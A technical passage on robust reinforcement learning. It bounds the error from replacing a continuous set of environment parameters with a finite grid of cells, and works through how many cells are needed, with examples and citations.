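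The constant $\bar K$ is the smaller of the two models' Lipschitz constants, so to compare a parameter $p$ with the representative $p_j$ of its cell, it is enough that $\gamma\alpha<1$ holds at $p_j$. The closed loop may be less stable elsewhere in the cell, as long as $L_{Tp}$ still bounds how much the dynamics there differ from those at $p_j$.

Later work compares whole families of tasks, but often by their optimal values. *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier et al., 2020) defines a distance between decision processes and proves that the optimal action values are Lipschitz with respect to it. An agent that has solved one task can then compute an upper bound on the optimal values of a new one, which speeds up its exploration. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) studies a decision process that changes gradually along a path. It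 shows that the optimal value functions along the whole path share one Lipschitz constant if $\gamma\kappa<1$, where $\kappa$ is the Wasserstein constant of the transitions in the state.

These results cannot replace $L_J$, because the optimal policy may differ for each parameter value. Suppose the action is a number between 0 and 1 and the reward at each step is $1-|a-p|$. An agent that knows $p$ chooses $a=p$ and always earns 1 per step, so the optimal return does not depend on $p$. A policy that does not know $p$ and always chooses $a=0$ earns $1-p$ per step, so its return falls at the rate $1/(1-\gamma)$ as $p$ increases. Conversely, if every policy's return has sensitivity at most $L_J$, so does the optimal return.

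Two recent results are closer to the fixed-policy problem. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026) studies large populations of agents, where the environment of each agent depends on how the others are distributed. For a fixed policy, its bound on the sensitivity to that distribution is

$$\frac{L_r+\gamma L_P R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma},$$

which has the same form as the total variation formula, with the population distribution in the role of $p$. The population may change at every step, and only the largest difference between the two population paths counts. The states are discrete, so the difficulty with deterministic continuous dynamics does not come up.

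The other result is relevant to policies with memory, which can use past motion to infer a hidden parameter. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) covers controllers that receive only noisy observations of the state and act on a belief, a probability distribution over possible states. It bounds the loss from designing the controller for a slightly wrong model. One of its results, for when the initial belief is also wrong, again has a similar condition, $\beta K_2<1$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor.

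The condition therefore appears repeatedly, and it is not just an artefact of the proofs. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) shows that Lipschitz rewards and dynamics do not guarantee a Lipschitz value function, using the rule $x'=\min\{2x,1\}$, which can double a small gap between states at every step. It also proves that, under further conditions, the optimal value becomes locally Lipschitz again if an adversary can shift the next-state distribution within a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius. However, that result applies to the rectangular model, not to a single parameter that stays fixed for the episode.

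## How far is the objective on cells from the true objective?

Suppose we have a valid return sensitivity $L_J$ and every cell of $P$ has diameter at most $\delta$. Write $c(p)$ for the representative of the cell that contains $p$. The two are at most $\delta$ apart, so

$$|J(\pi,p)-J(\pi,c(p))|\le L_J\,\delta$$

for every parameter and every policy considered. The error bounds for all the objectives follow from this inequality. If the cells are boxes with their representatives at the centre, $p$ and $c(p)$ are at most $\delta/2$ apart, and the bounds below hold with $\delta/2$ in place of $\delta$.

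For example, suppose friction is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, every value is equally likely, and a policy's return at friction $p$ is $20+80p$, so $L_J=80$. If the range is divided into four cells of width 0.25, each represented by its center, the returns at the representatives are 30, 50, 70 and 90.

| Objective | True value | Value on four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 60 | 60 |
| Rank-weighted, $k=1$ | 46.7 | 47.5 |
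| Distributionally robust, up to 0.2 of probability moved | 45.6 | 48 |
| CVaR, worst 10 per cent | 24 | 30 |
| Worst case | 20 | 30 |

Here $L_J\delta$ is 20, and the bound for central representatives is 10. The worst case reaches that bound exactly.

### The worst case

The representatives are themselves members of $P$, so the lowest return among them cannot be below the infimum over $P$. It cannot be far above it either. If $p$ is a parameter whose return is as close to the infimum as we like, the return at $c(p)$ is at most $L_J\delta$ higher. Together,

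$$\inf_{p\in P}J(\pi,p)\ \le\ \min_j J(\pi,p_j)\ \le\ \inf_{p\in P}J(\pi,p)+L_J\,\delta .$$

A grid therefore errs only in the dangerous direction, by making a policy look more robust than it is. Subtracting $L_J\delta$ from the minimum over representatives gives a lower bound on the true objective. In the example, this bound is $30-20=10$, or $30-10=20$ if we use the fact that each representative is at the center of its cell.

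Royset and Pee (2011), in *Rate of Convergence Analysis of Discretization and Smoothing Algorithms*, prove the same inequality with minimum and maximum swapped, for engineering design problems that minimise the largest of infinitely many functions. They point out that the argument needs no convexity or concavity in the uncertain parameter. A downhill search for the worst environment can get stuck in a local minimum, but the grid avoids this problem because it covers every part of $P$.

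In practice, only estimates of the returns are available. If each estimate is within $\eta$ of the true return, the safe lower bound is the lowest estimate minus $(L_J\delta+\eta)$. Random error tends to push the minimum down, since the lowest of many noisy estimates is often one that is too low by chance. This opposes the upward error of the grid, but the two need not cancel.

### Rank-weighted objectives and CVaR

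A rank-weighted objective depends on the returns only through their distribution, so it helps to write it in terms of quantiles. Let $q_\pi(u)$ be the smallest return $y$ such that a share of at least $u$ of the environments has a return of $y$ or less. Then

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\int_0^1 q_\pi(u)\,W(u)\,du .$$

In finance, this integral is called a spectral risk measure. It is applied to losses instead of returns, and larger losses get more weight. *Randomization of Spectral Risk Measure and Distributional Robustness* (Li, Tong and Xu, 2022) gives its form for a loss with finitely many possible values, which amounts to the same weighted sum as in the earlier example with five environments. You and colleagues compute this sum from the estimated returns at the representatives, so their score is exactly the quantile integral for the returns on cells.

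The quantile integral is also a better definition than the one with ranks $h(\pi,p)$. The preprint by You et al. treats the two as equal, but they agree only if no single return has positive probability. For example, if a policy earns 50 in every environment, every environment has rank 1, because all returns are at most 50. With $W(x)=(k+1)(1-x)^k$ and $k>0$, the weight at rank 1 is zero, so the formula with $h$ gives this policy a score of 0, while the quantile integral gives 50.

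To bound the error, draw $p$ at random from $D$ and compare the two numbers $J(\pi,p)$ and $J(\pi,c(p))$. The first has the true distribution of returns, and the second has the distribution on cells, since the draw lands in cell $j$ with probability $m_j$. They never differ by more than $L_J\delta$. So whenever the first is at most $y$, the second is at most $y+L_J\delta$, and a share $u$ of environments below $y$ implies at least a share $u$ of the cell distribution below $y+L_J\delta$. Each quantile on cells is therefore at most $L_J\delta$ above the true one. Exchanging the two numbers shows that it is at most $L_J\delta$ below. Writing $\hat q_\pi$ for the quantiles on cells and $\hat{\mathcal{E}}$ for the objective on cells,

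$$|\mathcal{E}(\pi)-\hat{\mathcal{E}}(\pi)|\le\int_0^1|q_\pi(u)-\hat q_\pi(u)|\,W(u)\,du\le L_J\,\delta\int_0^1W(u)\,du ,$$

and the last integral is 1 for a normalised weight. You and colleagues prove this bound in their preprint with two inequalities of the same kind.

The same argument gives the bound $L_J\delta$ for CVaR. When CVaR averages over the worst 1 per cent of environments, their weight $W$ is 100, but they make up only 1 per cent of the ranks, so the bound is not multiplied by 100. It also holds for the average and, in the limit, for the worst case.

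Unlike the worst case, these objectives can be too high or too low on cells. If each cell in the example had its lowest friction as its representative, the average on cells would be 50 instead of 60. However, if each representative's return equals the mean return of its cell, every rank-weighted objective is exact or too high. Replacing the returns in a cell by their mean raises the low returns and lowers the high ones, and a weighting that favours low returns gives more weight to the increase. This is why no entry in the right-hand column of the table is below the true value for the average, the rank-weighted score or CVaR.

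### Distributionally robust objectives

For any distribution $Q$ on $P$, let $\hat Q$ be the distribution that moves all the probability in each cell to its representative, so that $\hat Q$ gives $p_j$ the probability $q_j=Q(P_j)$. No probability moves further than $\delta$, and the expected return changes by at most $L_J\delta$. If we do this to every distribution in an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$, we obtain a set $\hat{\mathcal{U}}$ of distributions on the representatives, and

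$$\Big|\inf_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}[J(\pi,p)]-\inf_{q\in\hat{\mathcal{U}}}\sum_j q_j\,J(\pi,p_j)\Big|\le L_J\,\delta .$$

This is true for any ambiguity set. But a program needs $\hat{\mathcal{U}}$ described in terms of the cell probabilities, and how easy that is depends on the kind of set. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) list many kinds in their review *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Some limit how far $Q$ may be from a reference distribution, and others fix its mean or variance.

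**Density ratios.** One common family measures how much the density of $Q$ relative to $D$ departs from 1:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,D)=\int_P f\!\Big(\frac{dQ}{dD}\Big)\,dD ,$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. With $f(t)=t\log t$ this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and with $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ it is the chi-squared divergence. If $f$ is zero up to $t=1/\beta$ and infinite beyond, the set contains the distributions whose density is at most $1/\beta$ times that of $D$, and the lowest mean return over it is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta$.

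For these sets, $\hat{\mathcal{U}}$ has the same form and the same radius $r$. Suppose every cell has $m_j>0$. The average density ratio in cell $j$ is $q_j/m_j$, and since $f$ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives $m_jf(q_j/m_j)\le\int_{P_j}f(dQ/dD)\,dD$. Summing over cells shows that moving probability to the representatives never increases the divergence. Conversely, take any cell probabilities $q$ with $\sum_jm_jf(q_j/m_j)\le r$. The distribution that multiplies $D$ by the constant $q_j/m_j$ throughout cell $j$ has exactly this divergence, so it belongs to $\mathcal{U}$, and its image is $q$. Hence

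$$\hat{\mathcal{U}}=\Big\{q:\ \sum_j m_j\,f(q_j/m_j)\le r\Big\}.$$

Finding the most harmful $q$ is then a convex optimization problem in $n$ variables. For CVaR, the constraint is $q_j\le m_j/\beta$. The same holds for the total variation set, with $f(t)=|t-1|/2$, so the distributionally robust row of the table uses the limit of 0.2 in both columns.

**Wasserstein balls.** These contain every $Q$ with $W_1(Q,D)\le r$, and here the radius does change. Let $\hat D$ be the distribution with probability $m_j$ at $p_j$. Moving $Q$ to $\hat Q$ costs at most $\delta$, and so does moving $D$ to $\hat D$. By the triangle inequality,

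$$W_1(\hat Q,\hat D)\le W_1(\hat Q,Q)+W_1(Q,D)+W_1(D,\hat D)\le r+2\delta .$$

Conversely, any distribution on the representatives within $r-\delta$ of $\hat D$ is within $r$ of $D$ and is its own image, so it belongs to $\hat{\mathcal{U}}$. Thus $\hat{\mathcal{U}}$ contains the ball of radius $r-\delta$ around $\hat D$ and lies inside the ball of radius $r+2\delta$. To get a guarantee, an engineer can use the larger ball on cells and subtract $L_J\delta$ from the result.

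Using the original radius $r$ around $\hat D$ is simpler but less accurate. If $\hat Q$ is up to $2\delta$ too far from $\hat D$, mixing it with a little of $\hat D$ brings it back inside the ball. This moves $\hat Q$ by at most $2\delta$, so it changes the expected return by at most another $2L_J\delta$. The objective on cells is then at most $3L_J\delta$ above the true one and, by a similar argument, at most $L_J\delta$ below it.

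When every parameter belongs to the cell of its nearest representative, the partition is called a Voronoi tessellation and $\hat D$ is the Voronoi projection of $D$. *Pure Characteristics Demand Models and Distributionally Robust Mathematical Programs* (2021) contains a lemma on the Wasserstein distance between a distribution and its Voronoi projection. Li and colleagues centre a ball on the projection in a problem where the uncertain distribution describes a decision maker's attitude to risk.

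**Fixed moments.** Suppose an engineer knows that the average friction of the floors is 0.05 on the rescaled range, and $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution with this mean. The lowest of the four representatives in the example is 0.125, so no distribution on them has a mean of 0.05, and imposing the same condition on the cells gives an empty set. With small enough cells the set is not empty, but it still differs from $\hat{\mathcal{U}}$ because moving probability to the representatives can shift the mean by up to $\delta$.

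Liu, Pichler and Xu deal with this case in *Discrete Approximation and Quantification in Distributionally Robust Optimization* by proving a version of Hoffman's lemma, which bounds the distance from a point to a set of solutions by a constant times the amount by which the point violates the conditions. If a distribution on cells slightly misses the required mean, then a distribution that meets it exactly lies nearby in Wasserstein distance. They use this to bound the difference between the original and the discretised set, and then the effect on the optimal value. The extra constant depends on the moment conditions, so the error can be larger than $L_J\delta$. A follow-up, *Discrete Approximation Scheme in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Yuan and Zhang, 2019), measures the error in terms of the number of discretisation points.

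### From the score to the trained policy

So far the policy was fixed. Training chooses a policy by its score on cells, and the engineer wants to know how good this policy is by the true objective. Let $F(\pi)$ be the true objective and $\hat F(\pi)$ the one on cells, and suppose they differ by at most $e$ for every policy considered. Suppose also that the optimiser returns a policy $\hat\pi$ whose score on cells is within $e_{\text{opt}}$ of the best possible. For any other policy $\pi$,

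$$F(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat F(\hat\pi)-e\ \ge\ \hat F(\pi)-e_{\text{opt}}-e\ \ge\ F(\pi)-e_{\text{opt}}-2e .$$

The trained policy is therefore $(2e+e_{\text{opt}})$-suboptimal. The error $e$ counts twice because the grid score may be too high for the trained policy and too low for the best one. If the true scores are 50 and 59 and $e=5$, the grid scores can be 55 and 54, and the optimiser then picks the first policy, which is worse by 9. You et al. accordingly allot half of their tolerance to the optimiser's error and a quarter to each of the two grid errors. If the returns are estimates with an error of at most $\eta$, the bound grows by $2\eta$.

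For the worst case, $e$ counts only once. The grid never underrates a policy, so $\hat F(\pi)\ge F(\pi)$ and the last step in the chain costs nothing. Royset and Pee accordingly bound the total error by the discretisation error plus the optimisation error. The chain also shows that only the sensitivity of the trained policy matters:

$$F(\hat\pi)\ge F(\pi)-L_{\hat\pi}\,\delta-e_{\text{opt}},$$

where $L_{\hat\pi}$ is a Lipschitz constant of $J(\hat\pi,p)$ in $p$ for that one policy. The best policy may be as sensitive to friction as it likes.

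The weak point in all these guarantees is $e_{\text{opt}}$. For a neural network policy, nobody normally knows how far its score is from the best achievable. Royset and Pee remark that, without special structure, one cannot expect to find a global optimum of even the finite problem in finite computing time. Comparing two known policies does not require $e_{\text{opt}}$. If one beats the other by more than $2e$ on the objective on cells, it is also better on the true objective.

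### Why the bound has to hold for all policies at once

For any one policy with a continuous return, a fine enough grid gives an accurate score. This is not enough for training, because the policy changes with the grid. Let one available policy earn 80 at every friction value, and for each whole number $k$ let another policy $\pi_k$ earn

$$J(\pi_k,p)=50+50\cos(2\pi k p),\qquad 0\le p\le1 .$$

(The $\pi$ inside the cosine is the number.) With $k$ cells of equal width and a representative at the left end of each, $\pi_k$ earns 100 at every representative, so training on this grid selects it over the constant policy. But the true worst-case return of $\pi_k$ is 0. A grid with ten times as many cells includes representatives where $\pi_k$ does poorly, but $\pi_{10k}$ earns 100 at all of them. However fine the grid, the best score on cells is 100, while the best true worst-case return is 80.

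The Lipschitz constant of $\pi_k$ is $100\pi k$ and the cell diameter is $1/k$, so $L_J\delta$ stays at about 314 as the cells shrink, and the bound never becomes useful. Requiring a single $L_J$ for all policies avoids this problem because it rules out the policies with large $k$.

Such policies can arise in practice. A policy with memory can often infer the friction from how the robot's feet slip. If it was trained at only ten friction values, it can learn to act sensibly when it detects one of them and badly in between. Training selects policies for high scores at the representatives, so it also favours policies whose scores there overstate the true objective. Testing the trained policy at new parameter values can reveal this, although a finite number of tests cannot prove that $L_{\hat\pi}$ is small.

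### What converges as the cells shrink

If $L_J$ is uniform, the best score on cells differs from the best true score by at most the error bound, so it converges to the best true score as $\delta$ goes to 0. If $e_{\text{opt}}$ also goes to 0, the trained policy's true score converges to the best true score too.

The policy that is best on the cells need not converge as the grid becomes finer. Suppose that policies A and B both have a worst-case return of 50, A at friction 0.31 and B at friction 0.67, and that their returns rise at the same rate on either side. On each grid, the policy whose worst-case friction is further from the nearest representative scores higher. As the grid becomes finer, the higher-scoring policy can alternate between A and B forever. This doesn't hurt performance, since both policies are optimal.

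A weaker statement still holds if each policy is described by a parameter vector $\theta$, such as the weights of a network, that ranges over a compact (closed and bounded) set, and the return at each $p$ is continuous in $\theta$. Then every sequence of trained policies has a convergent subsequence, and the limit of any such subsequence is optimal for the true objective. If the weights are not bounded, they can grow without limit, and there may be no convergent subsequence.

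We can use semi-infinite programming to study how quickly the policies approach an optimum. López and Still, in *Semi-Infinite Programming*, define a semi-infinite programme as an optimisation problem with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. The worst-case problem has this form because we choose $\theta$ and a number $t$ to maximise $t$, subject to $J(\pi_\theta,p)\ge t$ for every $p\in P$.

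Suppose the true score falls by at least $a\,x^s$ when $\theta$ is a distance $x$ from the nearest optimum. The number $s$ is the order of growth. The trained policy loses at most $L_J\delta+e_{\text{opt}}$ in the worst-case objective, so its distance from an optimum satisfies

$$x\le\Big(\frac{L_J\delta+e_{\text{opt}}}{a}\Big)^{1/s}.$$

When $e_{\text{opt}}$ is negligible, the distance shrinks in proportion to $\delta$ if the objective has a sharp peak ($s=1$), but only in proportion to $\sqrt\delta$ if the peak is rounded ($s=2$). For $a=2$, a loss of 0.02 allows a distance of 0.01 at a sharp peak and 0.1 at a rounded one. If the growth condition holds only near the optimum, so does this estimate. *Discretization in semi-infinite programming* (Still, 2001) proves that the rate depends on whether the order $s$ is one or two, and on whether the grid includes boundary points of the parameter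 set in a specific way.

### When the error is quadratic in the cell size

The bound $L_J\delta$ allows the return to change at its fastest rate right next to the worst environment. If the minimum is smooth and lies in the interior of $P$, the opposite is true, because the slope there is zero. Let $p^*$ be the minimum for a fixed policy, and suppose that the second derivatives of $J$ in any direction are at most $M$ in its cell. If the cell is convex, then

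$$J(\pi,c(p^*))\le J(\pi,p^*)+\tfrac12 M\,\delta^2 ,$$

and the minimum over representatives is at most this much too high. For the return $20+400(p-0.37)^2$ on $[0,1]$, $M$ is 800. With $\delta=0.1$ the quadratic bound is 4, and with $\delta=0.05$ it is 1. The steepest slope on the range is 504, so the linear bound gives 50.4 and 25.2 for the same two cell sizes.

At a minimum on the boundary of $P$, unlike a smooth minimum in the interior, the return can rise with a nonzero slope into $P$, for instance when less friction always lowers the return. The return $20+80p$ is smooth, but with central representatives the error is 10 for four cells and 5 for eight. A representative at $p=0$ removes the error. In two dimensions the worst environment may lie on an edge of the rectangle, say at the lowest friction and a middling density. Representatives on that edge eliminate the linear error from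 friction, and if the return has a smooth minimum along the edge, only a quadratic error from density remains. The boundary points in Still's rates therefore matter in practice, and the grid should include the extreme values of each parameter as well as the values between them.

If the quadratic bound holds with the same $M$ for all policies, it can replace $L_J\delta$ in the bounds on the trained policy. The trained policy's distance from an optimal policy then shrinks like $\delta^2$ at a sharp peak and like $\delta$ at a rounded one. Royset and Pee mention such an improvement under additional assumptions about the worst-case parameters at an optimal solution.

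The error in the average is quadratic in $\delta$ even without an interior minimum or a zero slope, provided each representative is the mean of $D$ within a convex cell. Higher returns on one side of the representative then offset lower returns on the other, and only the curvature leaves an error, of at most $\tfrac12M\delta^2$. The $k=1$ score in the table also behaves this way, with its error falling from 0.83 with four cells to 0.21 with eight. For CVaR, averaging within a cell matters only where the cell's returns straddle the cut-off for the worst fraction $\beta$. If returns do not cluster near the cut-off, such cells have a total probability of order $\delta$, so the error is again quadratic once the cells are small. The error also contains a factor $1/\beta$, so CVaR at 1 per cent needs small cells before the quadratic rate appears.

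Robust training often produces policies whose returns lack the necessary smoothness. For example, a policy might sense the friction $p$ and choose the better of two gaits, with returns of $100-80p$ and $20+80p$. Its return is lowest at $p=0.5$, where it switches gaits. This minimum is in the interior, but it is V-shaped, so a representative 0.05 away overstates the worst case by 4, and halving the distance only halves the error.

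The worst-case objective can also have a kink in $\theta$. Training raises the return in the worst environment until another environment is equally bad, after which any gain in one means a loss in the other. If the two returns are $40+\theta$ and $60-\theta$, their minimum has a sharp peak at $\theta=10$. The error in $p$ remains quadratic despite this kink, and the policy converges faster because the growth is of order one. But the objective has no gradient at the peak, which makes the finite problem harder to solve. The constant $M$ can also grow during training. A policy that reacts abruptly to small changes in state may have a return that is smooth but so strongly curved that the linear bound is tighter at any computationally practical cell size.

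### Discretising actions instead of environments

A grid can also replace a continuous set of actions. Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, train a neural network to estimate the value of each action when an adversary chooses the next-state distribution from a ball around a reference distribution. They define the ball using the Sinkhorn distance, a version of the Wasserstein distance with an added entropy term that makes it easier to compute. Their main algorithm assumes finitely many actions, but they also quantify the error from replacing a continuous range of actions with a grid, assuming the reward is Lipschitz in the state and the action.

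An action grid has the opposite effect on the score. It removes options from the controller, so the best value on the grid is at most the true optimum, whereas a grid of environments removes options from the adversary and makes the score too high. The errors also accumulate differently. Suppose the robust value of taking an action and acting optimally afterwards is Lipschitz in that action with constant $L_Q$, and every action is within $h$ of a grid action. Each decision then loses at most $L_Qh$, and over the whole episode the loss is at most

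$$\frac{L_Q\,h}{1-\gamma}.$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because the controller uses the action grid at every step. The environment parameter is fixed for the episode, so its grid enters the objective only once, and $L_J$ already includes any accumulation over time. The two bounds also concern different adversaries. In the model of Lu and colleagues, the adversary chooses again at every step, which permits dynamic programming but means there is no longer a single hidden $p$. A bound on their action grid therefore cannot replace a bound on the cells of $P$, and a program that discretises both would need to account for both errors.

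## How small must the cells be, and how many are needed?

If every representative lies at the centre of its cell, the score on cells differs from the true score by at most $L_J\delta/2$. To keep this error within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, we choose the cell diameter

$$\delta=\frac{2\varepsilon}{L_J}.$$

If the return changes by at most 400 per unit of distance and an error of 20 is acceptable, the cell diameter $\delta$ is 0.1. Halving the acceptable error halves the diameter, but with several parameters it requires many times more cells.

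### From cell diameter to cell count

The simplest cells are cubes. In $d$ dimensions, opposite corners of a cube with edge $\ell$ are $\ell\sqrt d$ apart, so a diameter of $\delta$ allows an edge of $\delta/\sqrt d$. You and colleagues use this edge in their algorithm for dividing $P$. If the range of parameter $i$ has width $R_i$, the number of cells is

$$n=\prod_{i=1}^{d}\Big\lceil\frac{R_i\sqrt d}{\delta}\Big\rceil ,$$

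where the brackets mean rounding up. When every range runs from 0 to 1, this is about $(\sqrt d/\delta)^d$, or $(\sqrt d\,L_J/2\varepsilon)^d$ in terms of the tolerance. For fixed $d$ the count therefore grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^d$, which is also the rate that You and colleagues state for their algorithm.

| Number of parameters | $\delta=0.2$ | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
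| 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 64 | 225 | 841 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 160,000 | 2,560,000 |
| 7 | 105 million | 10.5 billion | 1.17 trillion |

Suppose a simulator takes one second per cell. At $\delta=0.1$, scoring a single policy takes about four minutes with two parameters, nearly two days with four, and about 330 years with seven. Training repeats this scoring after every policy update.

The number of cells scales as $\delta^{-d}$, so constant factors in $\delta$ matter a great deal. You et al. let $\varepsilon$ stand for the total loss of the trained policy. They allot only a quarter of it to each grid error and allow the representative to be anywhere in its cell, so their $\delta$ is $\varepsilon/(4L_J)$ for any valid $L_J$. For the worst-case objective with central representatives and a negligible optimisation error, $2\varepsilon/L_J$ is enough, which is eight times larger. Using the smaller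 $\delta$ multiplies the number of cells by 8 with one parameter, 64 with two, and about 2.1 million with seven.

Overestimating $L_J$ also increases the number of cells. If the derived constant is three times the true one, the cell count is about nine times too high for two parameters and about 2,200 times too high for seven.

Far fewer cells are enough when the worst case is smooth and lies in the interior of $P$. If each cell is represented by its center, the error is at most $M\delta^2/8$, where $M$ bounds the second derivatives. A tolerance of $\varepsilon$ therefore allows $\delta = \sqrt{8\varepsilon/M}$, and the number of cells grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{d/2}$. With seven parameters, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of cells by about 11 instead of 128. However, an engineer can rarely be sure in advance that the worst case will meet these conditions.

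### A worked example with one parameter

Consider a system whose state $s$ is a single number, with

$$s'=\theta s+a,\qquad a=-ks,\qquad \text{reward}=-|s|,\qquad s_0=1,\qquad \gamma=0.9 .$$

The environment parameter is $\theta$, which can be anything from 0.5 to 1.3. Left alone, the state dies out when $\theta$ is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. The controller has to choose one gain $k$ for the whole range. Each step multiplies the state by $\theta-k$, so the return is a geometric series:

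$$J(k,\theta)=-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.9^t\,|\theta-k|^t=-\frac{1}{1-0.9\,|\theta-k|},\qquad\text{if } 0.9\,|\theta-k|<1 .$$

The worst $\theta$ is the one furthest from $k$, so the best gain is the middle of the range, $k=0.9$. Its worst return, $-1/(1-0.36)=-1.5625$, occurs at both ends of the range.

Now divide the range into four cells of width 0.2 and choose the best gain for the representatives alone.

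| Representatives | Chosen $k$ | Worst return on cells | True worst return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints: 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.9 | −1.370 | −1.5625 |
| Left endpoints: 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 | 0.8 | −1.370 | −1.818 |

Training on the midpoints produces the right controller but overstates its score by 0.193. Training on the left endpoints produces the wrong controller, because it never includes a $\theta$ above 1.1. That controller's true worst return is 0.256 below the best achievable, but this can't be detected from the score on cells, which is the same for both grids.

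With midpoint representatives, bringing the error for $k=0.9$ down to 0.05 takes $8L_J$ cells, rounded up, because the range is 0.8 wide and each cell has width $\delta=0.1/L_J$. This number depends on where $L_J$ comes from.

| Source of $L_J$ | Closed-loop constant $\alpha$ | $L_J$ | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope of the return itself | not needed | 2.197 | 18 |
| General formula, closed loop measured directly | 0.4 | 14.06 | 113 |
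| General formula, closed loop composed from separate constants | 2.2 | none | no bound |

The slope is steepest at the ends of the range, where it is $0.9/(1-0.36)^2=2.197$. At this slope, 17 cells give an error of 0.05004, just above the tolerance, and 18 give 0.047, so 18 is the smallest number that works.

For the general formula we need the one-step constants. Changing $\theta$ by some amount moves the next state by that amount times $|s|$, which never exceeds 1 here, so $L_{Tp}=1$. The reward has $L_{RS}=1$ and depends on neither the action nor $\theta$. With $\alpha=0.4$ the formula from the Wasserstein derivation becomes

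$$L_J=\frac{0.9}{(1-0.9)(1-0.9\times0.4)}=14.06 .$$

This is 6.4 times the true slope, because the formula allows for the change in $\theta$ disturbing the state by the same amount at every step. The actual disturbance is proportional to the state, which shrinks to at most $0.4^t$ of its starting value, so it soon becomes negligible. A factor of 6.4 is tolerable with one parameter, but the same overestimate with seven parameters would multiply the number of cells by about 440,000.

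Since $\theta$ can be as large as 1.3 and the policy's Lipschitz constant is its gain of 0.9, the composed constant is $L_{TS}+L_{TA}L_\pi=1.3+0.9=2.2$. This gives $\gamma\alpha=1.98$, so the series in the derivation diverges. The sum again does not account for the feedback cancelling much of the dynamics.

All three rows are for the gain $k=0.9$, but a guarantee made before training has to cover every gain that training might produce. For gains between 0.8 and 1.0, the steepest slope is 2.975 and the number of cells rises to 24, and widening the range to between 0.5 and 1.3 raises the slope to 11.48 and the number of cells to 92. At $k=0.1$ the return at $\theta=1.3$ is minus infinity, so no grid is fine enough for a set of policies that includes such gains. Since the worst-case guarantee depends only on the sensitivity of the trained policy, an engineer can first train on a moderately fine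 grid, then bound the trained policy's sensitivity and refine the grid if the bound is too large.

Knowing the shape of the return helps more than knowing any of these constants. In this system, $|\theta-k|$ is always largest at an end of the range, so two representatives at 0.5 and 1.3 are enough to give the exact worst case for every gain.

### Scaling the axes

Cubic cells make sense only if a one-unit change is comparable across all parameters. The division algorithm of You and colleagues uses the same edge length for every parameter in its original units, but their density range is 500 wide and their friction range is only 0.6 wide. An edge of 5 produces 100 cells, each a thin slice of density that contains the whole range of friction. All friction values in a slice share one representative, so the grid gives no protection against slippery ground. Dividing the friction range in half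 requires an edge of 0.3, which also divides density into 1,667 intervals, for a total of 3,334 cells. (The 100 or 256 cells in their experiments presumably come from dividing each range separately.) This problem does not arise in their Reacher task, a simulated arm, because the two ranges have similar widths of 0.042 and 0.03.

Rescaling every range to run from 0 to 1 removes the dependence on units. It also treats each parameter as equally important over its range, which may be false. To do better, let $L_i$ be the steepest rate at which the return can change when only parameter $i$ varies. If $P$ is a box, we can get from one parameter vector to another by changing one component at a time, so

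$$|J(\pi,p)-J(\pi,p')|\le\sum_{i=1}^{d}L_i\,|p_i-p_i'| .$$

For cells with edges $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_d$ and central representatives, the error is at most $\tfrac12\sum_iL_i\ell_i$, and the number of cells is about $\prod_iR_i/\ell_i$. We want the fewest cells for a given error. Minimising the logarithm of the count under the constraint $\tfrac12\sum_iL_i\ell_i=\varepsilon$ gives the condition that $L_i\ell_i$ is the same for every axis. Hence

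$$\ell_i=\frac{2\varepsilon}{d\,L_i},\qquad n\approx\prod_{i=1}^{d}\frac{d\,L_iR_i}{2\varepsilon} .$$

Each axis contributes an equal share of the error, so a cell's edge length along an axis depends on how sensitive the return is to that parameter, not on the width of the parameter's range. If the return is twice as sensitive to one parameter as to another, the first parameter's intervals are half as long.

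Suppose the return changes by at most 0.4 per unit of density and 500 per unit of friction, and the tolerance is 25. The formula gives intervals of 62.5 for density and 0.05 for friction, so we need 8 × 12 = 96 cells. Cubes with an edge of 0.1 in the original units have almost the same error bound, 25.02, but we would need 6 × 5,000 = 30,000 of them. Simple rescaling, with each range divided into 10 equal intervals, gives 100 cells and an error bound of 25. It is nearly optimal here because the product $L_iR_i$, which bounds the change in return across a parameter's whole range, is similar for density (200) and friction (300).

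The cells' proportions matter more when one parameter has little effect. Suppose the return can change by only 10 across the density range and by 490 across the friction range. Rescaled squares still need 100 cells for a tolerance of 25. Leaving density undivided contributes an error of at most 5, and dividing friction into 13 intervals keeps the remaining error below 20, so 13 cells are enough. Leaving such an axis undivided effectively lowers $d$ by one, which is the most useful way to reduce the number of cells in a high-dimensional problem.

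To estimate the cells' proportions, an engineer can vary one parameter at a time around several different settings and record the steepest change for each parameter. These measurements can miss a steep region, so a guarantee can't rely on them as values of $L_i$. They can still help set the shape of the cells, which depends only on the ratios between the $L_i$. These ratios can change during training. For example, a policy that learns to cope with low friction may become more sensitive to density.

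### A published test of bin width

Xu, Ma and Li (2022), in *Quantification before Selection*, tested how much the width of the bins matters in practice. Their method, Active Dynamics Preference, chooses which simulator parameters to train on next. It splits each parameter's range into bins and keeps scores for the bins in two tables. This relies on what they call a continuity hypothesis, that a score measured at one parameter value is informative about nearby values.

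One test compared bin widths of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on a scale from 0.8 to 1.2, which gave each parameter 400, 40, 8 or 4 bins. Only the width of 0.1 gave worse results. Eight bins per parameter worked as well as 400, which is encouraging for anyone limited to a coarse grid. The test does not measure discretisation error, though, because the bins only guide the choice of training environments. A policy can train well on environments chosen from rough scores even when those scores would be poor estimates of its worst-case return.

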